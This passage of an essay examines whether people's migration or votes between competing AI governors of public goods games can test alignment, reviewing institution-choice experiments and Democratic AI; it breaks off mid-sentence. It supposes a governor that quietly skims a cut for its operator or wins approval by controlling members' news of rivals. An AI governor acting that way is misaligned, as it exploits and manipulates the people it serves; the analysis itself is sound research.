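# Letting people choose among competing AI governors as a test of alignment

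## The question and the game behind it

An AI governor is an AI system that sets or applies the rules of a group of people. It may tax them, share out what they have pooled, reward members who help the group or punish members who do not. Economists call whoever holds this role the social planner, and *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the AI systems that researchers have tried in it. One set income-tax brackets in a simulated economy, and another divided a common pot among human players. When several governors each run a group and people may switch between groups, their choices can be recorded. That record could serve as a test of alignment, meaning roughly whether a governor serves the people under it, but how good a test it is depends on why people switch.

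Suppose twelve people play a thirty-round game with two common funds, A and B, each run by a different AI system. Each person picks a fund at the start of every round. Six start in A and six in B. By round ten A has nine members, and by the end it has eleven, leaving the twelfth person in B with nobody to share with.

We can't judge the system running A from the head count alone, because several causes could produce the same count. A's rules may be better. The generous players may have happened to start there, so everyone else did well to follow them. A may have had one good early round and B a bad one. Or A's governor may quietly take a cut, which people put up with because B is worse.

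In *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, Bai, Wei and Xue (2023) registered a similar experiment. Groups of four vote on whether to adopt an AI system that scores each member's contributions and, in one version, docks the earnings of low scorers. One randomly chosen member's vote decides for the group, and the group votes again halfway through the twenty rounds. Participants choose between an AI governor and none, whereas the people in the example choose between two AI governors.

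### The public goods game

Both funds work like the linear public goods game, the standard laboratory model of a group that has to pay for something together. The numbers here are those of Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, who repeated in seven laboratories an experiment that let people move between groups with different rules. In each round a player first picks a group, then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to pay into that group's pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members, whatever each of them paid. A player who pays in c tokens, in a group of n, therefore earns

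payoff = 20 − c + (1.6 ÷ n) × (the sum of everyone's payments)

If all four members of a group pay in their 20 tokens, the multiplier turns the pool of 80 into 128, and each member gets 32. If one member pays nothing, the pool of 60 becomes 96, and each member gets 24. The three who paid end with 24 tokens, while the fourth ends with 44, because that member also kept the original 20.

| Members who pay 20 | Share of the pool | A payer earns | A non-payer earns |
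|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

A free rider is a player who takes a share of the pool but pays in little or nothing. A member who stops paying gains 12 tokens whatever the others do, going from 32 to 44 if the other three all pay and from 8 to 20 if none of them do. But if all four stop paying, they end with 20 each instead of 32. This happens because a token in the pool is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 (1.6 ÷ 4) to the person who put it there.

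When people can move between funds, the temptation to free ride in fund A grows as more people join it. A player loses a net 0.2 on each token paid in a group of two, 0.6 in a group of four and about 0.87 in a group of twelve, while full cooperation still earns each player 32. With equal shares and no other rule, people usually do free ride. Tacchetti and colleagues report that players quickly learn that paying little earns them most, and the common fund tends to collapse over the rounds.

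A governor can change this. In a group of four, a fine of 0.7 tokens for every token held back makes contributing the better choice, because contributing a token costs a player only 0.6. If the threat works, nobody pays the fine and everyone earns 32 tokens. A governor could also drop equal sharing and return to each player 1.6 times what that player put in, which removes the temptation to hold tokens back. Either rule should draw people out of a fund whose governor does nothing.

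A worse rule would also attract sensible people if their only alternative were a collapsed fund. Suppose the governor imposes the same fine but keeps a tenth of the multiplied pool for its operator. Paying in is still the better choice, and each member now earns 28.8 tokens. This is 3.2 fewer than without the cut, but far more than the 20 they would earn in a collapsed fund.

### What counts as an aligned governor

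Letting people choose among governors can test alignment only if a popular governor could lack it. Some definitions of alignment rule that out. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI system to win players' votes, and their paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), describes value alignment as the problem of building systems whose behaviour people prefer. If that is all alignment means, the fund with the most members has the more aligned governor by definition.

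Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system might align with, including a person's revealed preferences, which their behaviour shows, and informed preferences, which they would have if rational and informed. Gabriel gives three objections to relying on revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer what harms them, often because they do not know that it will. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, they adapt to bad circumstances and come to ask for little. This last objection fits the skimming governor well, because players who have known only collapsed funds may think 28.8 tokens a generous return.

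Informed preferences deal with ignorance, but, as Gabriel concedes, a perfectly informed person may still want to hurt somebody else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same difficulty when it asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. The difficulty is hard to avoid with governors because groups have neighbours, and a governor that enriched its own members by draining the other fund would be very popular.

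A governor is aligned to the extent that its rules and actions serve the people it governs, as those people would judge if well informed, without shifting burdens onto outsiders. The skimming governor is better aligned than one that lets the fund collapse, but less aligned than one that takes no cut.

"Well informed" is the difficult part of this definition. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with an AI system partly constructs people's preferences, so a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that gain compliance by shaping what people want. A governor that supplied its members' only news about the other fund could win their approval through that news rather than by governing well, so the information has to come from another source. This is manageable in a token game, where the experimenter knows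 every rule and payoff and can explain them to the players, but it is much harder outside the laboratory.

### Choosing by moving

A revealed choice is what people pick when the pick affects them, as opposed to what they say they prefer. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two. Its 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that might choose on their behalf, with real money at stake. An agent given only a person's past choices predicted 74% of that person's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

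The participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them, and they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. So although their choices among lotteries were decent evidence of their taste in lotteries, their choices between AI agents were poor evidence about the agents. The comparison with governors is loose, because these participants had not seen either agent at work, whereas people who switch funds every round see results. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the two kinds of choice are equally good evidence.

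Foot voting means choosing rules by moving to the group that has them. The economic case for treating such moves as information goes back to Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. Governments find it hard to learn how much people value a park or a school, because a resident who understates the value may avoid some of the tax and still use the park. Tiebout argued that "the act of moving or failing to move" reveals residents' demand for public goods.

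Tiebout stated that his result requires people to be fully mobile, know how the communities differ, have many communities to choose from and need no local job. Their preferences must also be set before they move, and what one community does must not help or harm another. Twelve people with two funds can move freely and may have good information, but they have few options, and *Constructive Alignment* disputes that their preferences are set beforehand. Even if every assumption holds, the model only shows which of the available packages suits people best, and one that would suit them better might not be available.

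The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a political argument for the same mechanism. In *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (2012), he points out that one ballot almost never decides an election, but a person who moves has a good chance of affecting the outcome. In *How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom*, he adds that this gives foot voters better reason to inform themselves, and he extends the idea to choices in the private sector, which would presumably include a choice among commercial AI governors.

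People can respond to bad rule by moving elsewhere or by staying and trying to change things. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, contrasts the rich detail of voice with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". A member who leaves without complaining about the fine doesn't reveal that the fine was the problem. Exit can even hide discontent. If customers drift back and forth between two equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Two skimming governors could likewise trade members for thirty rounds while their membership numbers looked healthy.

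Language models can also be the players. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) has them choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), language-model agents join, leave and re-form groups under self-interested leaders. These simulations are useful for working out a mechanism, but they are weak evidence of what people would choose.

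### When a choice is evidence

A governor's popularity is evidence that it is aligned only if people choose aligned governors more often than misaligned ones. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which people choose aligned governors divided by the rate at which they choose misaligned ones. If it is 1, a win is no evidence either way, however many people did the choosing. The further it rises above 1, the stronger the evidence from a win. The odds that a governor is aligned after it wins are the odds before the win multiplied by this ratio.

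A governor wins a contest when it draws more people than its rival. Suppose that, against the same field of rivals, aligned governors win 80% of their contests and appealing but misaligned governors win 60%. A win then multiplies the odds that a governor is aligned by 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33. For an observer who thinks a new governor is equally likely to be either kind, a win moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 3, which raises the probability that it is aligned from 50% to about 57%. An observer who began at 10% would end at about 13%.

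This result depends mostly on the 60% rate at which misaligned governors win, a figure that people who cite a governor's popularity seldom supply. If misaligned governors won only 20% of the time, the same victory would raise a 50% prior to 80%, and if they won 80% of the time, it would leave the prior unchanged. With the original figures, a defeat is more informative than a victory. It lowers a 50% prior to 33%, because aligned governors lose 20% of contests and misaligned ones lose 40%.

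Three wins with three fresh groups of people would raise the probability to about 70%, provided that the contests are independent. A bigger crowd in a single contest may not help much. If eleven people each looked into fund A and joined it on the merits, their choices amount to roughly eleven observations. If three did so and the other eight followed them, the number is closer to three.

There are three main views of how much people's choice of governor can show about alignment. The first is that choice measures alignment, so the governor people choose is the aligned one. The second is that choice disciplines governors, because members could leave, whether or not the most popular governor is the best. The third is that people can choose a governor that isn't aligned, because what attracts them may not serve them. Anyone who holds one of these views has to consider three other explanations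 for a governor's popularity, none of which requires its rules to be better. One is sorting, in which different kinds of people end up under different governors, so the results reflect who is there as well as the rule effect, which is the difference the rules make to the same people. Another is lock-in, in which people would prefer a different governor but stay because leaving is hard, slow or useless unless others leave too. The last is the first-impression effect, in which an early result or a prior attitude decides a choice that longer experience would have reversed.

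## Experiments in which people chose their institution

Around the year 2000, economists began letting the players in their experiments choose the set of rules, or institution, they would play under. In the best-known of these experiments, published in *Science* in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students move between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group whose members could not. Most of the students started in the group without punishment and reward, but by the end nearly all of them were in the other group.

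This case is encouraging for anyone hoping to judge governors by their popularity, because the players could move at no cost, saw how both groups were doing, and converged on the group that paid better. A large replication has confirmed most of the result. But in another experiment, people who had tried both sets of rules voted by large majorities against having any punishment.

### The 2006 experiment

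Gürerk's dissertation, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007), includes the *Science* article and describes the procedure in full. The students were all from the University of Erfurt and played in seven populations of twelve. They sat at computers in separate booths, could not talk, and never learned who the others were. Each population played thirty rounds of three steps each.

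Each player first chose between a sanctioning institution, whose members could pay to reward and punish each other, and a sanction-free institution. The instructions used neutral names, calling the sanction-free institution group A and the sanctioning institution group B. They described group B as the one where members could influence each other's earnings.

Players then learned how many people had joined each group. They played the public goods game within their own group, with the 20 tokens each and multiplier of 1.6 described earlier, and then saw what each member of their group had contributed.

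In the last step every player in both groups received 20 more tokens. Players in the sanction-free institution kept them, while those in the sanctioning institution could spend them to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target 1. Punishment therefore destroyed 4 tokens, counting the one the punisher spent, while a reward only moved a token from one player to another. Both could make a group richer only by changing how much people contributed to the pool.

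With the extra 20 tokens, a player earned 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed anything. At one euro per 100 tokens, the difference was 12 cents a round.

Few people choosing a town or an employer know as much about the alternative as these players did. At the end of each round, they saw every player's contribution, earnings, and sanctions given and received, in both institutions. The experimenters left out names and shuffled the order each time so nobody could follow one person from round to round. From the second round on, players choosing an institution also saw the average contributions and earnings in both, and the average rewards and punishments in the sanctioning one.

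In the first round, 31 of the 84 students (36.9%) joined the sanctioning institution. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the sanction-free institution. Fifteen of the 31 contributed at least 15 tokens, and eleven of those fifteen punished people who had contributed little. Punishment lowered earnings in the sanctioning institution, where members earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the sanction-free one. Free riders, whom the study defines as players contributing 5 tokens or less, earned the most of all in the sanction-free institution, at 49.7 tokens, but only 30.2 in the sanctioning one.

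At first, the most successful behaviour was to join the sanction-free institution and contribute nothing, and more players did this in the second round. But free riders depended on other people's contributions, so they earned less as contributions in their group fell. From the fifth round on, players who contributed 15 tokens or more under sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, and players began to move to the institution with sanctions.

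By round ten, members of the sanctioning institution were paying in about 90% of their tokens. In the last round it had 78 of the 84 students (92.9%), and they paid in 19.4 tokens each. Averaged over all thirty rounds, contributions were 18.3 tokens under sanctions and 2.9 without them. Final-round earnings were 51.4 tokens in the sanctioning institution, close to the maximum of 52, and 41.9 in the other. (Gürerk puts final contributions in the sanction-free group at zero and the later replication's table puts them at 3.2. Only six people were left there, so little depends on which is right.)

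Players also changed their behaviour when they moved. About 80% of those who switched into the sanctioning institution contributed more than they had the round before, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Of those who switched out, 71% contributed less. This is some evidence that contributions depended on the rules as well as on the kind of person each institution attracted, although players chose when to move.

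Of the newcomers, 63% started punishing free riders as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by contributing their tokens and leaving the punishing to others. Gürerk takes this as a sign that people conform to the habits of the group they join. By the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't, because hardly anyone was left to punish.

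Rewards contributed little to this. A player who received a token of punishment paid in about 0.44 tokens more in the next round, while rewards had no reliable effect. Gürerk and the same co-authors later offered some players a choice between punishment and no sanctions, and others a choice between rewards and no sanctions. Punishment alone worked as well as punishment and rewards together. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019), a survey of 39 experiments, reports that in the rewards version about 80% of players chose the reward institution throughout, but its members paid in only 52% of their tokens on average, and slightly less as time went on.

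The share of players an institution attracts can be a poor guide to its quality. An institution whose members contributed about half their tokens attracted 80% of the players, and one whose members contributed nearly all of theirs attracted 93%. Each was competing with a group that had no way of dealing with free riders, and against such a weak rival a mediocre institution can be almost as popular as an excellent one.

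### Repeating it in seven laboratories

The 2006 result came from seven populations at one university. All seven favoured the sanctioning institution, but with so few populations, the result could have been statistically insignificant if one had clearly favoured the alternative. Lo Iacono and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment between October 2019 and July 2021 with 1,008 people, 144 in each of seven European laboratories. They used the original software and translated the original instructions.

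Before collecting any data, the researchers registered their criteria for success in the last round. The sanctioning institution had to hold a majority in significantly more than half of a laboratory's twelve populations and at least 75% of the laboratory's players overall. Contributions and earnings both had to be significantly higher there than in the sanction-free institution. Five laboratories met every criterion, while Oxford and Warsaw each missed at least one.

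| Laboratory | Choosing sanctions, first round | Choosing sanctions, last round | Last-round contribution, with / without sanctions | Last-round earnings, with / without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erfurt (2006) | 36.9% | 92.9% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59.0% | 81.3% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 54.9% | 88.2% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Oxford | 56.9% | 63.9% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |
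| Utrecht | 56.3% | 91.7% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 68.8% | 91.7% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 52.8% | 83.3% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60.4% | 96.5% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |

Oxford fell short on both membership and earnings. Warsaw had enough members, but their earnings were not significantly higher than those of people outside.

The figures in the table explain why. If nobody punishes, a group whose members contribute c tokens on average earns 40 + 0.6c per head. Warsaw's members contributed 18.0 tokens, so they would have earned 50.8 without punishment. They earned 45.8, so punishment reduced their earnings by about 5 tokens each. The same calculation gives a loss of about 6 tokens in Oxford, below 2 in the other five laboratories, and about 0.2 in the original experiment. Players in Oxford and Warsaw were therefore still punishing heavily in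 the last round, when it was too late for a punished free rider to contribute more. Punishment was also least effective in these two places. Each token of punishment raised the target's next contribution by 0.31 tokens in Oxford and 0.41 in Warsaw, compared with 0.64 in Valencia.

The Erfurt students were reluctant to join the sanctioning institution at first, but in each of the seven new laboratories more than half of the players started there. This majority was statistically significant in Valencia and Zurich. The institution therefore grew from a small minority of players to nearly all of them only in Erfurt. In Oxford, its share rose by only seven percentage points in thirty rounds.

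The early losses recurred in both Erfurt and Bologna. In Erfurt, members of the sanctioning institution earned 36.7 tokens a round before round five, compared with 42.6 outside it. After round five they earned 47.1, compared with 41.4. Someone who joined at the start and stayed would have earned about 6 tokens a round less than people outside, then about 6 more, and broken even around round ten. In Bologna the early loss was almost 8 tokens a round and the later gain less than 3, so such a person would have broken even between rounds fifteen and twenty.

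The earnings advantage of sanctions took longest to appear in Valencia. Earnings under sanctions became significantly higher only after round ten, when they averaged 44.2 tokens compared with 40.7 without sanctions. Before that they had averaged 37.3 compared with 41.8, and a member who stayed throughout would not have recovered the difference until after round twenty. If the experiment had lasted only ten rounds, earnings would have favoured the sanction-free institution. Membership was again a poor guide to performance, since Valencia's sanctioning institution was as popular as Utrecht's although its members contributed barely half of their tokens.

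Lo Iacono and colleagues acknowledge that, because they copied the original prices and group sizes, they can't tell how expensive punishment could become before people abandoned it, or whether larger populations would manage as well. The pandemic also forced them to cancel planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, so they ran the experiment only in European laboratories.

A bigger gap between these experiments and AI governors is that neither institution has anyone in charge. Members of the sanctioning institution police each other at their own expense, whereas an AI governor would decide for everyone. Lo Iacono and colleagues list centralized sanctioning among the arrangements that future experiments should add to the competition.

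### Adding a central authority

Dannenberg and Gallier describe an experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues (2016) that gave people three options: no punishment, punishment by other members, and punishment by one randomly selected person from outside the group. Players chose again every four rounds, for 32 rounds. The figures they saw for each other's contributions were always correct in one version of the experiment, correct nine times in ten in another, and correct half the time in a third.

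Both kinds of punishment were unpopular at first. By the end, more than 80% of players had chosen one or the other when the information was perfect or nearly so, and more than 60% when half of it was wrong. The advantage in contributions and earnings shrank as errors became more common, as expected, since a punisher who can't tell who contributed will often fine the wrong person. An AI governor that misread its members' behaviour would have the same problem.

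Fehr and Williams (2017), also in the survey, offered four options. One was the standard game without punishment. The second let members punish each other, much as in Erfurt. In the third, members first said how much they thought people should contribute, saw the average answer, and then contributed and punished. The fourth began the same way, but only one member, elected by the group, could punish.

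Within a few rounds, about half the players were in the group with an elected punisher, and the other half were in the one that exchanged expectations and let everybody punish. Contributions in both groups were between 90% and 100% from the start, and because little punishment was needed, there were no early losses to recover. Players soon left both the standard game and the second option, which almost nobody ever chose.

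In the Erfurt experiment, 93% of players chose mutual punishment when the only alternative was no punishment. Practically no players chose it when punishment with an agreed standard was also available. The Erfurt students had picked the better of their two options, but their choice could not show that a small change to the rules would have spared them the costly first rounds.

Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2019) tested an institution that was closer to an algorithm. They assigned people to either a standard public goods game or a version with automatic punishment, which made free riding always unprofitable but carried a fixed cost. People could then switch in every round. Dannenberg and Gallier report that contributions were about 90% with automatic punishment and 40% without it, and that about 75% of players ended up in the version with punishment.

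The experimenters had set the payoffs so that the players as a group would earn most if everyone stayed in the standard game, where they started, and contributed everything. By that measure the migration was a mistake, but it was reasonable for each individual because people in the standard game were not contributing everything and showed no sign that they would. People compare institutions as they are, including the failings of the other members, so the most popular one may not be the one that would be best if everybody behaved well.

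### Votes against punishment

*Endogenous choice of institutional punishment mechanisms to promote social cooperation* (Botelho, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly the opposite of the Erfurt result. In 2005, 180 students at the University of Central Florida, split across thirteen laboratory sessions, played a public goods game in pairs. They played ten rounds in which partners could punish each other and ten in which they could not. Some students had the punishment rounds first and others had them second. Each group then voted on the rules for one last round, in which every token was worth ten times as much.

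In four sessions the students never met the same partner twice. A majority voted against punishment in all four, with 18% of the students in favour overall, and in one session all 26 students voted against it. In the other nine sessions the experimenters drew partners at random, so two people could meet again. A majority also voted against punishment in eight of those nine. The exception was a group of ten, 60% of whom voted for it.

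Punishment raised average contributions in Florida from 5.5 tokens to 7.4, but it lost the vote because it lowered students' earnings. They spent more on punishing, and lost more by being punished, than they gained from the extra contributions. In the statistical analysis, students who had earned more without punishment were 64 percentage points more likely to vote against it, while the amount their partners had contributed made no significant difference.

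Botelho and colleagues also reexamined two experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that economists often cite as evidence that punishment sustains cooperation. In the versions with changing partners, contributions rose with punishment, but total earnings were about 12% to 17% lower than without it. If those players had voted based on their earnings, they would have rejected punishment in almost every round.

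Participants in Erfurt chose punishment while most groups in Florida voted against it, probably mainly because punishers in Erfurt were more likely to benefit from it. In Florida, a student who punished a free rider paid for it at once, and if the free rider then contributed more, the benefit usually went to somebody else. In Erfurt, the same twelve people stayed in one population for thirty rounds, so a reformed free rider was likely to pay into a pool that the punisher shared. Some of the Florida data fit this explanation. Where partners could meet again, each additional possible partner made a vote against punishment about 1.6 percentage points more likely. But the evidence for this effect is weak, and two groups even smaller than the one that voted for punishment gave it very little support.

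How long people try an institution also matters. The Florida students had ten rounds with punishment, about as long as the Erfurt institution needed to make up its early losses. In several Florida sessions the first round with punishment was disastrous, apparently because some students were still finding out what the punishment button did. Those losses weighed heavily in a comparison of two ten-round averages. Students who had the punishment rounds second were 22 percentage points more likely to vote against punishment than those who had them first.

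A vote is also a harder test than migration. The eleven Erfurt students who punished free riders in the first round could join the institution they wanted without anyone's permission. They made it work at their own expense, and the others could see the results. Under majority rule, they would first have had to persuade at least half of their population while the institution was losing money. Migration also lets people choose their company along with their rules, whereas a vote leaves the free riders in the group.

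Finally, the Florida students voted once, for a single round, while the Erfurt students in the *Science* study chose thirty times. Repetition can matter a lot, as in an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues (2018) that Dannenberg and Gallier describe. Groups of six played a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats. They could adopt a rule that lowered all payoffs, especially the payoff to cheating. Only 46% of the players voted for it. Groups that adopted it cooperated at least 94% of the time and earned more than groups that did not, so many people had voted against their own interest. When groups could vote again before every round, the share that adopted the rule rose from 55% to 90%.

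The Florida and Erfurt studies disagree about whether punishment raises earnings, but in both, people tended to favour the institution that earned them more. This suggests that we can learn from such choices, provided that people have had long enough to see the earnings and that earnings are the right thing to look at.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) told people that they would live under a machine, which none of the experiments described so far did. They put people in groups of five. Four members had 200 points each and decided how much to contribute to a common project, while the fifth was an outside observer. Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 points had to be punished and could choose whether the computer or the observer would do it.

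The experiment had three versions. In one, the computer and the observer both had to follow the same table, so someone who paid in 100 points lost 95 whoever did the punishing. Another version added a harsher table, with a penalty of 150 points for the same offence. The computer picked between the two tables at random, while the observer could choose. In the last version, players knew only that they would lose some points.

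Rule-breakers preferred the computer when the size of the penalty was uncertain and they had broken the rule badly. They may have expected a human observer, but not a computer, to be angry with them. They rated punishments by people and by the computer as equally fair, except that a person who chose the milder penalty seemed fairer.

These choices give some evidence of how people want to be punished, but very little evidence of which punisher is better for the group, because only people who had broken the rule could choose. Those who had contributed everything had the most to gain from effective enforcement, and they were not given the choice.

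In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) let everyone affected choose who would decide. They ran an online experiment with 362 people from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool. Participants first earned tokens through a coin toss (luck), a counting task (effort) and a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The experimenters then paired them up and asked each whether another person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, the experimenters followed one participant's choice, picked at random.

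The person was an uninvolved participant, whom the experimenters paid a flat fee and told to make a fair decision. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany had said what they considered fair for each kind of earnings. It treated their answers as probabilities, so if one participant had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, it left the tokens as they were about 76% of the time and split them equally about 22%. Participants knew that the algorithm relied on a survey, but not how it worked in detail.

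Participants chose the algorithm in 733 of 1,152 decisions, or about 64%. The researchers had expected people to choose it mainly to avoid a biased human. To test this, they told some participants which of two paintings the others, including the human decision maker, had preferred. This is a well-known way to create a mild sense of belonging to different teams. The information made little difference, as participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time without it and 64% with it.

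Once they saw the decisions, however, participants were slightly more satisfied with those made by people, even after the researchers controlled for how many tokens participants had won or lost. They considered the algorithm's decisions just as fair. Chugunova and Luhan trace part of the dissatisfaction to the algorithm's design. It handled each kind of token separately and partly at random, so its results sometimes fit no recognisable principle of fairness, and participants disliked those results most.

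So most people chose the decision maker whose decisions they later liked slightly less. They made all six choices before seeing any outcomes and had no chance to choose again afterwards. With feedback after every round, as in the Erfurt experiment, some might well have switched. The 64% therefore measures what people expected from an algorithm and is weak evidence of how well this one served them.

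People can judge a machine more harshly when they only rate it than when they have to choose. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge. The difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the human hardly looked at it. It disappeared completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. These are opinions about other people's cases, so they don't show what participants would choose for themselves. But they suggest that a token human reviewer can increase approval of a machine without improving its decisions.

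### What the experiments ranked

All of these studies compared institutions by how many people chose them, how much members contributed or earned, or how fair and satisfying members found the decisions. None first used a separate standard to determine which institution was aligned and then checked whether people chose it.

Earnings in a token game are a reasonable proxy for how well an institution serves its members, since only tokens are at stake. But earnings are usually reported as averages, which can hide how individual members fare. In the first round of the Erfurt experiment, free riders who joined the sanctioning institution earned 8 tokens less than its average member. Most people would say they deserved it, but that judgement rests on a view about fairness, not on the earnings. Botelho and colleagues point out that punishment could make most people richer while leaving a few with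 almost nothing, and that some of those who gained might then vote against it.

The migration experiments also left out outsiders, whom a governor might harm without losing members. Each group kept the proceeds of its own pool, so no institution could enrich its members by taking from another group. No institution had an owner with separate interests, either. The sanction-free institution in Erfurt was ineffective, but nobody had designed it to exploit its members.

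The experiments show that well-informed people usually leave an institution that fails to stop free riding if a more profitable one is available. But none of the experiments included a skimming governor among the choices, so they don't measure how often people choose a governor that is appealing but misaligned, which is the figure the likelihood ratio depends on most.

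## The view that the governor people choose is the aligned one

Some researchers treat a vote between governors as a measurement of alignment. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to divide a common fund among four players. They describe the players' votes as "a quantification of how value-aligned the mechanism is", where the mechanism is the rule that a governor follows. If they are right, letting a group try two AI governors and vote between them shows which one serves the group better.

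### Choices compared with opinions

People answering a survey have no money at stake, so they can give the answer that sounds generous or the one that first comes to mind. In the experiments of Koster and colleagues, players voted on which governor would run a further block of paid rounds. Anyone who voted for the nobler-sounding rule over the more rewarding one stood to lose money. The experimenters also removed any reason to vote tactically. A governor's chance of running those rounds equalled its share of the four votes, so each vote raised that chance by 25 percentage points. Players seem to have voted largely for their own benefit. They answered seven questions after voting, and the best predictor of a player's vote was which governor the player said would leave them individually better off.

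People can also use a choice to express knowledge they couldn't put into words. Suppose four players each hold ten coins and may pay any whole number of them into a fund. There are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible combinations of payments, and a complete rule has to divide the fund after every one. Nobody would fill in a questionnaire covering them all. Balaguer and colleagues instead asked players to compare two games they had just played, so one vote covered everything a governor did in ten rounds, but it doesn't show which part of the governor's conduct the player liked.

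The last argument is that voting spares the developer from deciding whose values count. A governor could aim for the most wealth, the most equality or the best reward for effort, and philosophers have long disagreed about which is right. Koster and colleagues count it as an advantage that AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, don't have to pick one.

This argument is only partly right. Somebody still has to decide who votes, how to count the votes and which governors compete. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must choose the competing governors, and even present this choice as one way for people to keep control of the process. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the researchers also chose the electorate (workers on crowdsourcing platforms) and the rule for combining their preferences. So the developers' values can still affect the result, though less directly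 than if they had written the objective themselves.

### Why movers might know more than voters

Somin's argument that foot voters have better reason to inform themselves also supports this view. Somin writes in *How Judicial Review Can Help Empower People to Vote with Their Feet* that one ballot has about a one in sixty million chance of deciding an American presidential election, so a voter who spent a week studying the candidates would gain almost nothing from it. Economists call the decision not to bother "rational ignorance". Voters also have little reason to correct their own biases, and many behave like fans cheering for a team.

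*Foot Voting, Decentralization, and Development* (Somin, 2018) cites polls from before the 2014 congressional elections in which only 38% of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives. Somin suggests that most people put more effort into choosing a television than into choosing a president because they actually get the television they choose. A person deciding where to live similarly gets the place they choose.

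Heather Gerken, another legal scholar, objected that party labels let poorly informed voters choose sensibly, and that moving may cost too much. In his reply, *Of Parties, Moving Costs, Hedgehogs, and Foxes* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Somin accepts that labels are a useful shortcut but denies that either point seriously weakens the advantage of foot voters.

The argument applies fairly well to AI governors. Someone who picks a fund gets that fund's governor, so they have a reason to find out how the governor behaves. But this incentive is not enough if the information isn't available. Participants in Ellis and Huang's study, who had not seen either AI agent at work, chose between them no better than chance even with their own money at stake.

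Foot voters also have a reason to learn only what a governor will do for them, just as a person buying a television need not ask how it will affect the neighbours. Better information would therefore not deter self-interested players from choosing a governor that drained the other fund.

### Training a governor to win votes

The best-known attempt to build a governor on this principle is Democratic AI, described by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They used the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, but players could start each round with different numbers of coins, and a governor decided how to divide the multiplied pool. In every group of four, one player received ten coins a round, and the other three all received the same number, either two, four, six, eight or ten.

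The researchers compared their AI governor with three simple rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the pool equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they paid in. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's share on the fraction of their coins they paid in, so a player who gives four coins out of four gets the same share as one who gives ten out of ten. The table shows what each rule would pay in a group where one player has ten coins and the others have four.

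| Rule | All pay in everything: rich player / each of the others | Rich player pays in only 5: rich player / each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.8 / 8.8 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 16.0 / 6.4 | 8.0 / 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.8 / 8.8 | 3.9 / 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a rich player who pays in ten coins gets back only 8.8 and would do better to keep them. But if the rich player stops paying, the others get 6.4 coins each instead of 8.8. To win votes, a governor therefore has to give the three poorer players a good return without causing the rich player to stop paying.

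Koster and colleagues trained their governor in four steps. They first recorded how about 4,000 people played under various rules in pilot experiments.

Next they built simulated players. These were neural networks that learned to predict a person's next payment from what everyone in the group had held, paid and received. Training the governor on live players would have been too slow and expensive. The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a vote was how much a player had received from the fund relative to that player's coins, so the researchers used the formula

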